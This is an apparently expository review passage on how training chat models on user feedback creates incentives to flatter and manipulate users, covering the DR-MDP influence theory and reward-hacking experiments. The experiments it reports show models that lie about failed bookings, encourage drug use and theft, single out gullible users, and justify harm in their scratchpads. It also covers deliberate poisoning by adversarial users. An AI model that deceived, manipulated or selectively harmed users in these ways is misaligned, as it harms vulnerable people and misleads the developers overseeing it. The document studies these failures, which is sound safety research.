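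How often models give in to a user's objection depends on what the message says and how much they can write before answering. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the objection from the alternative answer the user offers. For short factual questions, almost all the persuasive effect comes from the alternative answer. An objection without one could make models abandon correct answers, but it didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that such an objection can lead to useful self-correction if the model has room to reason before it answers. SDPO scores the tokens of an old reply without letting the model reason about the objection, which may make the model more likely to defer to a mistaken user.

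Ignoring objections would also do harm, because many are right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in replies and gave models accurate feedback about them at two levels of detail. The feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of successful revisions by an average of 9 points at one level and 3 at the other.

Another difficulty is that only mistaken users correct a correct answer. Suppose 100 people ask about Australia's capital, 95 accept "Canberra" and move on to another topic, and 5 insist on Sydney. OpenClaw-RL can count the 95 as approval, outweighing the 5 objections. In SDPO, the 95 unrelated messages contribute almost nothing, so the 5 objections have disproportionate influence. RLHI makes rewrites only from the 5 objections, so its filter is the main protection against training on the wrong answer.

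Users may also mislead a model on purpose. SDPO's developers warn that their method doesn't distinguish benign messages from adversarial ones, and that someone could steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour over many interactions. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections may "poison the model" and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) proposes sorting feedback before training on it. The system splits a message into parts and compares each with the original request. A part is a Fix if every valid answer must satisfy it, a Spec if it only selects among valid answers, and a Null if it is ambiguous, irrelevant or in conflict with the request. Fixes change the model's default behaviour through a version of SDPO. For Specs, a second component learns when a similar refinement is appropriate, and Nulls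 produce no positive update. "YES or NO only" would probably be a Spec, so the model wouldn't start giving everybody one-word answers. No valid answer names Sydney, so that correction should be a Null. However, the model itself does the sorting, and if it accepts the user's claim, it may label the false correction a Fix.

### Manipulation with corrections instead of scores

When the reward comes from the user's next message, the café owner's thanks for an encouraging but wrong forecast reinforce every word of it, including the profit figure. The vote in OpenClaw-RL has the same weakness. It also gives +1 when a user moves on, so the model can be rewarded for talking someone out of a justified complaint.

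SDPO reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Praise can produce strong positive credit, so flattery that draws praise can still become more common. But the credit for a particular word depends on how much the follow-up changes the probability the model assigns to that word. If the model doesn't treat the owner's thanks as evidence that the profit figure is right, the figure gets little credit.

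Training on rewrites leaves the least room for rewarding manipulation, because praise creates no training pair. A manipulative reply that keeps the user happy is not directly reinforced, but it is not corrected either. Only replies that users object to become the rejected half of a pair, and these may include frank replies.

A user can also ask for flattery outright. If the café owner answers a frank forecast with "Could you be more encouraging?", all three methods treat this as a correction, and the model can get the reward without manipulating him. But in the SDPO experiments, one simulated user disliked empty praise such as "Good question", and training on that user's follow-ups taught the model to leave it out.

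## How the horizon changes the incentive to influence users

With the café owner's immediate scores, the model learned to flatter him when the horizon was longer, but with a next-message reward, flattery increased the model's reward even at a horizon of one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory that covers both cases. Most training methods treat the preferences of the person judging the replies as fixed, but this theory allows them to change, including through the system's influence.

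### A user whose judgement can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- the situations x that can arise, which in a chat are the possible conversations so far
- the user's possible cognitive states c, which cover everything that affects how the user judges a reply, including preferences, beliefs and mood
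- the replies y that the system can give
- the probability P(x′, c′ | x, c, y) that a reply leads to a particular new situation and cognitive state
- a reward function R<sub>c</sub>(x, y) for each cognitive state

The same reply to the same message can therefore have different scores, depending on the state of the user who judges it. The model doesn't specify which of these scores a developer should maximise.

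To say that a system influenced somebody, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a policy that always does nothing. People's tastes and moods drift anyway, and the natural evolution is the set of paths they might take under this policy, with the probability of each. A policy π influences the user if it changes those probabilities:

$$P(c_1,c_2,\dots\mid\pi)\neq P(c_1,c_2,\dots\mid\pi_{\text{nothing}})$$

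An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the user. If even one optimal policy preserves the natural evolution, there is no incentive, because the system can do equally well without influencing the user.

This definition covers both good and bad influence. A warning about the rent changes what the café owner believes, and so does a lie about it. The definition also covers side effects. A model rewarded only for being unpredictable would get no extra reward from changing its users, but its random replies could still change them. Everitt and colleagues (2021) had defined a narrower incentive, which exists only if control over the user's state would change how much reward the system can get. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can be harmful. They concede that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. Even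 a chatbot's refusal to answer may affect the user.

### Whose judgement counts

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | Score for a conspiracy theory | Score for doing nothing |
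|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

In a second example with the same mathematical structure, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana when she is tired and doesn't want to hear from it, but she will be glad of the nudges once she is energised. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable.

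Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Four of them differ only in which version of Bob does the judging and whether later steps count.

*Real-time reward* uses his judgement at each moment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_{c_t}(x_t,y_t)$$

Multi-turn training with a thumbs rating after every reply is close to this. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because Bob still dislikes them, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, influence returns 100(H − 1) − 100 and doing nothing returns 10H:

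| Horizon | Return from influence | Return from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Influencing Bob yields more reward than leaving him alone when the horizon is at least three steps. The paper's main text gives the same threshold, although two tables in its appendix give lower ones. The threshold depends on how much reward the system gives up by influencing him. If leaving Bob alone yielded 60 per step instead of 10, the threshold would rise to six steps, and if it yielded 100 or more, influencing him would never yield more reward.

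*Initial reward* scores every step with R<sub>c₁</sub>, the reward function Bob has at the start. A developer comes close to this by training a reward model on a user's present preferences and then optimising whole conversations against it. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and converts him again if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would later have questioned them.

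An assistant that acts on a user's initial judgement doesn't always preserve that judgement. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

*Final reward* scores every step by Bob's state after the last one, as a single rating at the end of a conversation does. The first conspiracy theory no longer carries a penalty, because the converted Bob approves of it in hindsight. Influencing Bob now yields 100H, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so it yields more reward even at a horizon of one.

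*Myopic reward* counts only R<sub>c<sub>t</sub></sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), Bob's judgement of the current step at the time it happens. Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF as myopic if each step is a single reply.

The best action depends on the objective and on how Bob starts out:

| Objective | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
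| Real-time reward | Influence him if the horizon is three or more | Influence him |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Final reward | Influence him at any horizon | Influence him |
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Influence him |

A myopic system doesn't turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one when he arrives, all four objectives favour keeping him one, even though he would have recovered if the system had done nothing.

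### Higher ratings for worse replies

Carroll and colleagues object that adding up Bob's real-time rewards treats scores from two different versions of him as if they were on the same scale. This answers a possible defense of real-time reward, which is that converting Bob is right if his scores are right, because he dislikes one step and enjoys all the rest. If the natural Bob knew that the developer would add up the scores, he could prevent his conversion by scoring it low enough. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

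Another of their examples is more troubling, because both versions of the user agree. In a chat, the user's two states could be an ordinary mood and a flattered one. The labels are added here, but the scores are from the paper:

| User's mood | Score for a frank reply | Score for a flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| Flattered | 25 | 20 |

Flattery puts the user in the flattered mood, and frankness restores the ordinary one. In either mood, the user prefers the frank reply by five points, so real-time reward with a horizon of one favours frankness. With a horizon of two, flattery followed by frankness returns 0 + 25 = 25, while two frank replies return 5 + 5 = 10. Over longer conversations, the best policy is to flatter on every turn except the last.

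The policy gets more reward by flattering the user, because flattery raises the user's ratings of everything, even though each flattering reply is worse by the user's own standards. In this case, a horizon of one gives the better result if the user's score reflects their mood before the reply.

### Clickbait pays at once

Clickbait attracts more clicks than honest news at first, but readers who fall for it become disillusioned and click less later. Carroll and colleagues find that a recommender with a horizon of one, which counts only the immediate click, shows clickbait to readers who are not yet disillusioned.

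Suppose a trusting reader gives news a score of 1 and clickbait 1.5, and a disillusioned reader gives them 0.2 and 0. Clickbait causes disillusionment, and one item of news restores trust. (These numbers are invented.) Over two steps the possible returns are:

| Sequence | Return |
|---|---|
| Clickbait, clickbait | 1.5 |
| Clickbait, news | 1.7 |
| News, news | 2.0 |
| News, clickbait | 2.5 |

The longer horizon removes clickbait from the first step but not from the last, where the reader's disillusionment comes too late to lower the return. The optimal policy in the paper also shows clickbait at the last step. If the recommender instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step, any horizon longer than one step removes clickbait completely, because clickbait would always lower the return from a later step in the plan.

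Multi-turn training on conversations of fixed length has a last step too, and the incentive there is the same as in single-turn training.

### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing somebody's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes can't do it within an episode, so it can't learn that doing so increases reward. A shorter horizon rules out such slow strategies but leaves quick ones available.

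A longer horizon also gives slow influence time to make up for its early losses, as with Bob, and it counts later losses, as with clickbait. Whether influence is worthwhile can therefore change more than once as the horizon grows. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system must choose at the start between doing nothing and influencing throughout. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing earns −10 on each of the first two steps, 9 on the third, and one point less on each step after that.

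| Horizon | Return from influence | Return from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 16 would find no problem at either and might wrongly conclude that the horizons between them were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they call such cases contrived.

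Most systems also have several ways of influencing people, and the horizon may affect each one differently. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but over the longer horizon the recommender learns to get users addicted.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours influence at long enough horizons in a simple class of DR-MDPs. The theorem has four conditions:

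- There are finitely many situations and replies, and each reply has one certain outcome.
- The user has two cognitive states, a natural one, c<sub>N</sub>, at the start and an influenced one, c<sub>I</sub>.
- The user moves from c<sub>N</sub> to c<sub>I</sub> only if the system gives a particular reply in a situation that it can reach.
- The user can't go back.

Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run, when the system follows policy π from situation x and the user starts in state c:

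$$\bar r(\pi,x,c)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}R_{c_t}(x_t,y_t)$$

Write x<sub>1</sub> for the starting situation and x<sub>I</sub> for the one just after the influencing reply. Suppose that, for some positive number ε, there is a policy π with

$$\bar r(\pi,x_I,c_I)-\max_{\pi_N}\bar r(\pi_N,x_1,c_N)>\varepsilon$$

where the maximum is over policies π<sub>N</sub> that never influence the user. Then there is a horizon beyond which every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences the user.

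In words, if influenced users can give higher ratings on average than uninfluenced ones, influence pays once the horizon is long enough, however much it costs to bring about. The cost is a fixed amount, L. The later gain is at least about ε a step, so after h further steps the advantage is roughly εh − L, which is positive once h exceeds L/ε. With Bob, the first step loses 110 compared with doing nothing, and each later step gains 90. Two later steps are enough to recover the loss, which gives the horizon of three again. (Bob himself falls outside the theorem because he can go back, but the best policy never lets him.)

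Carroll and colleagues call this class relatively broad, but real people have more than two states of mind, respond unpredictably and sometimes change back. The theorem also doesn't establish how long a chat would have to be before influencing the user raises total reward, or that shorter chats are safe. Nor does it imply that the influence is harmful, since a tutor who turns a bored pupil into a keen one may meet the same conditions.

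### Why earlier papers disagreed

Researchers had given conflicting advice about horizons. Carroll and colleagues cite *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, as advocating short ones. The paper is about systems that change the data they later receive, such as a recommender that changes which users it has. An incentive to cause such changes is hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. Krueger and colleagues want to keep these incentives hidden, because a developer can then discourage manipulation of preferences without listing every way of doing it. However, they warn that changing the training set-up can reveal a previously hidden incentive.

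Farquhar and colleagues (2022) and Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, had given examples in which influencing users increases reward at a horizon of one. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender system, Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some incentives to influence users. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test of the idea succeeded.

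Each side is right about some kinds of influence. A short horizon protects Bob in his natural state, and a longer one protects readers from clickbait. Neither helps when influence raises reward immediately and never lowers later ratings, because influence is then optimal at every horizon.

A developer could instead change the objective. Carroll and colleagues propose accepting a policy only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This would allow some influence, such as helping a person who is stuck between two careers, if all their possible future selves agree that being stuck is worse. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Each of the eight objectives in the paper either permits influence that looks undesirable or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

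*Constructive Alignment* (2026) discusses the DR-MDP model and emphasises that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count. It proposes treating the way people's evaluations develop as part of what a system should be aligned with.

### What this implies for single-turn training

Carroll and colleagues define myopic reward using the user's judgement from before the reply, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up has already read the reply. If one conspiracy theory converts Bob before he reaches the button, he gives it 100 instead of −100, while doing nothing still earns 10. If one compliment puts a user in the flattered mood, flattery scores 20 instead of 0, while frankness scores 5. In both cases, single-turn training now favours influence, because judging a single reply after it has taken effect is the same as final reward with a horizon of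 one.

Carroll and colleagues leave open whether feedback in standard RLHF reflects the judge's state before or after the reply. They also suggest treating each token as a step, which makes one reply a long sequence judged at the end. On this view, RLHF resembles final reward, and a model can learn to win over an annotator by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They admit that this stretches the idea of changing preferences, since it implies that each token can alter how the annotator sees the reply.

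The protection that a horizon of one offers therefore depends on how quickly influence works. When users rate each reply right away, single-turn training doesn't reward influence that raises only the ratings of later replies, unless those later effects affect training in another way, such as through retraining. But it does reinforce influence that raises the rating of the same reply.

These conclusions are about optimal policies. Training may never find the optimal policy, especially if influencing users takes many coordinated steps, or it may settle on a harmful policy that isn't optimal. The theory can't predict how often either happens, because that depends on the model, the users and how training explores different replies.

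## Experiments that trained models on exploitable user feedback

Theory can show when influencing users would increase a model's reward, but not whether ordinary training will teach the model to do it. Williams and colleagues (November 2024, published at ICLR 2025) tested this by training chat models on ratings from simulated users. Some or all of these users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could lead them to give good feedback. The models learned to lie, to encourage drug use and to target the users on whom this worked. In two of the four settings, including the one with the best-known result, each conversation contained only one model reply, so the models learned harmful behavior there without any reward from later turns.

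### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, who each bring a different situation.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates every reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program ranks the conversations by their average rating. The top sixteenth get a thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth get a thumbs-down, and the program discards the rest.
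4. The program updates the model on the labelled replies, and the next round starts with the updated model.

A company could run the same loop on live users by retraining regularly on their clicks. Williams and colleagues converted ratings into thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback because language models were very bad at giving sparse feedback directly. Each rating is an average of the scores the rating model might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns 70 per cent probability to an 8 and 30 per cent to a 6, the reply gets 7.4.

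A thumbs-up applies to one reply, with no second reply to the same prompt for comparison, so DPO doesn't fit this kind of data. The researchers used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. For a reply y with a thumbs-up, KTO increases

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-z\Big]\Big)$$

and for a reply with a thumbs-down, it increases the same expression with the sign inside the brackets reversed. Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model, z estimates how far the model has drifted from that copy on average, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The number β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how quickly the function flattens out. Once a good reply has become much more probable than it was, further increases bring little benefit.

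Keeping only the extremes gives rare replies more weight. If two conversations in a batch of 160 encourage a harmful plan and both rank in the top ten, they make up 1.25 per cent of the batch but 20 per cent of the positive examples. The next version of the model will encourage such plans more often, and some of its new samples may go further.

If a conversation has one reply, the label depends only on that reply's rating, so the training is single-turn. If it has two, both replies get the label of the whole conversation. The first reply therefore gets credit for the second reply's rating, so the training is multi-turn with a horizon of two.

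### Four settings

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, and no training run used the same opening twice. In the first set of experiments, every user was gameable.

| Setting | Replies | What users reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for something harmful they want to do | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
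| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with their ideology | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not hearing about errors | To lie about bookings or talk users out of them |
| Action advice | 2 | A good experience, which may follow a harmful action | To leave out risks and nudge users to act |

Before training, the model showed almost no problematic behaviour, apart from some cases in action advice. KTO relied on random sampling alone to find higher-rated replies, and the best-rated behaviour often went directly against the model's safety training. Harmful behaviour nevertheless appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained the model to imitate its highest-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

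In a therapy-talk example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards says she is thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and advises her on how to keep anyone from noticing. The reply earns its reward immediately because she asked for someone to tell her the risk was acceptable. Political questions work the same way, except that the model has to infer the user's views from the question.

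In booking assistance, the software that makes the reservation always fails, and the user can't see the failure. The model learned three ways to avoid a bad rating. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or ignored the failure and kept asking for details. The false claim avoids a bad rating because the user rates the reply before finding out that no booking was made.

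Action advice was the only setting built around a later effect of the model's advice. A user who is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asks the model what to do. After the model's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of the model's next reply.

As with flattery in the café example, encouragement could therefore get a lower rating than caution on the first turn and still earn more reward over two turns. The researchers didn't report a version of action advice that gave the first reply credit only for its own rating, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed reward from both turns to learn this behaviour.

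Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. A model trained on action advice also lied about failed bookings, a situation that wasn't in its training. Training Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also increased harmful behaviour, so the results aren't limited to one model or to very small models.

### How far the simulation determines the result

The rating model's instructions described the user's preferences, so it did not have to infer that users like harmful replies. For therapy conversations about overspending, the instructions stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For booking assistance, they stated that the user didn't like errors, and the assistant's instructions added that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it.

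The experiments therefore show what training does if some users reward such replies, but not how often real users would. Nobody told the model to encourage addiction or invent bookings, and it had to learn to do so despite its earlier training. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful actions to lead to better ratings. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it would be.

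Another limitation is that the experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also used it to rate the trained model, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The trained model may partly have learned what a Llama model rates highly when it plays a user. GPT-4o-mini also measured harm in most of the experiments.

In response to the criticism that the simulated users are unrealistic, the researchers argue that only a small minority of real users need to behave like them, because a model can learn during training to identify that minority.

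### Harming 2 per cent of users

To test this, the researchers mixed gameable and non-gameable users in therapy talk, where each conversation is one user message and one reply. The prompt also contained notes that the app had supposedly kept from earlier conversations, including the user's age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The rating model's instructions also differed, so that a gameable user wanted approval for overspending while a non-gameable user wanted advice against it.

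When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to harm those users and behaved normally with the rest. It harmed gameable users almost as much when they were a small share of the population as when they were a large one.

The training was single-turn, so the model earned no reward for making a user dependent, learning more about them or improving their mood for a later reply. It could identify its targets because the prompt described them, and those targets also supplied the reward.

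The arithmetic explains why a small share can be enough. Let J<sub>G</sub> be the average reward from gameable users and J<sub>N</sub> the average from everybody else:

$$J=0.02\,J_G+0.98\,J_N$$

If the model can't tell the groups apart, it must treat all users alike. Encouraging harm then increases total reward only if the gain from each gameable user is more than 49 times the loss from each other user. If the prompt reveals which users are gameable, the model can raise J<sub>G</sub> without lowering J<sub>N</sub>, and encouraging gameable users is optimal however few of them there are. A smaller share of gameable users only weakens the training signal for this behaviour.

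In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5 per cent of its training text is about Paris. For a service with a million rated conversations, 2 per cent would be 20,000. The experiment did not measure this effect of scale, but the argument is a reason not to be reassured by a low percentage.

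### When the cues are hidden or faint

Describing a user as gullible gives the model a strong hint, so the researchers also tried other cues, with gameable users making up half the population. In one test, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The notes on gameable users mentioned red objects, such as a lucky armband, and the notes on the others mentioned blue ones. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and did so faster than when users were described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that words such as "gullible" may make a model more careful at first and so less likely to try harmful replies.

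Removing descriptions of vulnerability from the prompt would therefore not be enough to protect vulnerable people. The model can use any detail that tends to accompany gameable feedback as a cue instead, even if that detail is unrelated to why the feedback is gameable.

Three further tests removed the notes completely:

| What distinguishes the users | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear differences in the opening message | The model learned harmful behaviour faster than with the notes |
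| Faint differences in the opening message | It struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two |
| Nothing, because the opening messages were identical | With two turns, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20 per cent of those with others |

In the last test, the model could only find out who it was talking to from the user's response to its first reply. It often misjudged users, but it still harmed gameable users nearly four times as often as other users. The 75 per cent may also be close to the highest possible score. The judge often didn't count encouragement of milder problems, such as overeating, as harmful unless it also saw that the user was gullible. The researchers estimate that this limited the score to about 85 per cent.

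These tests are the best direct evidence in the paper that longer conversations can make targeting easier. They don't show that the improvement comes from giving a reply credit for later turns, because adding a second turn changes two things at once. The first reply gets credit for the second rating, and the second reply can draw on another message from the user. The extra message may explain the whole improvement, and a model trained only on the second reply, with a horizon of one, would have the same information. Longer credit would matter if the model learned to choose a first reply that led users to reveal more about themselves, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

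The simulated users also revealed more than real users might. In two-turn therapy conversations, they had instructions to press the chatbot for decisive answers and seek validation of their feelings.

The result with identical openings can't simply be combined with the 2 per cent result. Suppose 75 per cent of gameable users and 20 per cent of others write something that prompts a harmful reply. If the two groups are equally large, 79 per cent of the users harmed are gameable. If only 2 per cent of users are gameable, 7 per cent of those harmed are. Harmful replies then increase average reward only if the model gains more than about 13 times as much from each gameable user it harms as it loses from each other user it harms. Targeting a small minority requires a more reliable cue, such as the notes in the prompt or perhaps a longer conversation.

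### Horizons of up to ten turns

In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as ten turns and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and conclude that their method wasn't a good enough optimiser for long conversations.

The explanation is plausible, because a thumbs-up for a ten-turn conversation reinforces all ten replies, regardless of which ones led the user to give it. Multi-turn reward may also have had little to add, since a model can already get high ratings in one turn when users reward encouragement immediately. A better test of multi-turn reward would use a setting in which manipulation raises ratings only after several turns.

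The null result therefore doesn't show that long horizons are safe, and it isn't evidence that they are more dangerous. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve, but their experiments couldn't test this.

### Safety data and filters

As a possible safeguard, the researchers mixed two public safety datasets into every round of training, using the preferred replies as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. Harm fell only slightly in some settings, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data.

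They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations selected for training and remove the harmful ones. They tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked reliably across the settings.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the overt harm. By the end of training in therapy talk, it was rejecting almost every conversation, yet the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues think that the model extrapolated from the mild cases that got through. If slightly more indulgent replies keep earning better ratings than slightly stricter ones, training can push the model towards even more indulgent replies that the filter would reject, even if every harmful example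 is removed.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model steered users away from booking more often. It told one user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the failed booking and that hiding the error was deceptive. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one manipulative behaviour leaves the incentive for another in place.

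The subtler behaviour is also harder to measure. GPT-4o-mini served as the filter and also judged most results, so it may have missed the same steering in both roles, although the judge had more specific instructions about what to look for.

### Benchmarks that missed the harm

The researchers gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its response to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether it gives more favourable feedback on an argument, poem or proof that the user claims to like or to have written. The toxicity test has the model complete sentences and measures how offensive the completions are.

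Scores rose a little for models trained only on users whose feedback could be gamed, in therapy conversations or political questions. When 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. After training on action advice, the sycophancy score improved while the harmful behaviour got worse. Adding safety data to the therapy conversations improved the scores considerably but did not solve the problem, so the better scores could give a developer false confidence.

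The tests failed partly because their quiz questions didn't include the cues that set off the behaviour, such as notes about a lonely user who trusts everything the chatbot says. Security researchers call a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger a backdoor. They usually study backdoors that somebody planted on purpose, but ordinary training on feedback produced this one by accident.

In reply to a reader's question, one of the researchers suggested adding the gameable users' traits to the benchmark prompts, and expected this to make the scores much worse. This check would take little work if a developer knew which traits to add, but the favourite-colour test suggests that a developer might not know. Checking the model's replies in the kinds of conversation used in training is more promising, but it requires access to those conversations, and GPT-4o-mini had trouble recognising the subtler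 harms even in them.

### Reasons written to fit the reward

Finally, the researchers took a model trained on therapy talk with 10 per cent gameable users and asked it to write its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it replied. Training had not used a scratchpad, so it had not rewarded or punished what the model wrote there.

One of its users, Pedro, runs a restaurant and has been off methamphetamine for three days. He is exhausted and asks whether he should take a small dose to get through the week. When his notes describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model writes in its scratchpad that he needs the drug to keep his job, then tells him to take it. When the notes describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model warns him against a relapse and suggests exercise or meditation.

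In its scratchpads, the model almost always gave the user's wellbeing as the reason for the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). To make such a justification as hard as possible, they wrote a prompt in which thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 samples. In a few other cases, it wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerability.

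The model's written reasoning is weak evidence about what caused its replies. It may not describe the process that produced the answer, and the scratchpad instructions pushed the model to keep looking for deeper motives until it reached a root cause. The researchers used such extreme instructions because milder ones led to vague explanations. But the comparison between the two versions of Pedro shows that a model can recognise the relevant trait, use it to decide whom to harm, and still describe the result as help, so asking the model to check its own advice would give a developer little protection.

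Two later experiments, neither of which used feedback from users, suggest that this also happens outside therapy talk. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained the same Llama model with a similar KTO method on tasks such as answering harmful requests or choosing between immediate and delayed payoffs. When they gave the model written principles that opposed what it had learned, it used more motivated reasoning as training went on. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models trained to have a particular character, once rewarded for breaking their rules, also argued that the rules didn't apply.

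### An independent test with eleven models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted therapy talk, action advice and political questions so that the model gave a single reply. They used GRPO to train eleven older chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable. The researchers measured the difference between the harm done to gameable users and to others, so a model that treated everyone equally badly would not score highly.

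Models again learned to target gameable users, but which models did so depended on the setting. The table gives rank correlations with the harm difference, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on the sycophancy benchmark means a less sycophantic model.

| Setting | Model size | General capability | Sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
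| Therapy talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Action advice | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Targeted harm decreased with model size in therapy talk and increased with it in the other two settings. The sycophancy benchmark was a good predictor only in action advice, since its correlations in the other settings could be due to chance. Most of the other safety benchmarks were not predictive.

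To find out why therapy talk and action advice differed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step. In therapy talk, the prompt casts the chatbot as a therapist and states that the user is vulnerable. In action advice, the chatbot is a general assistant, and the only cue is that gameable users write as if they want approval. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and harm. The correlation approached the negative one in therapy talk only after the researchers also stated the users' traits explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings, but they are also better at exploiting hints in how users write.

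The protection came from safety training and not from size alone. Two models with 7 billion parameters but no chat and safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. A developer couldn't have spotted the risk by sampling replies before this training. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed no difference between the two groups of users at the start, yet the 4-billion version ended up worse than the smaller ones.

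The training method may explain why some of the larger models resisted in the new experiments. GRPO compares five replies to the same prompt, so if a model gives a harmful reply once in 200 attempts, only about one group in forty will include a harmful reply. The method used by Williams and colleagues ranks conversations from many different prompts and trains only on the highest- and lowest-ranked, which gives a rare harmful reply more weight. The new experiments also used only 600 prompts per model, and longer training might have overcome more of the resistance.

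Their analysis of the ratings also shows that replies can win users' approval without being harmful. In therapy talk and action advice, cautious phrases and advice to see a professional lowered gameable users' ratings, but asking the user questions raised them. The harm score alone explained 65 per cent of the variation in ratings for political questions, 29 per cent for action advice and 5 per cent for therapy talk. These figures cover only the replies that the models wrote, so a low figure can mean that few of those replies were harmful, rather than that users wouldn't have rewarded harmful ones.

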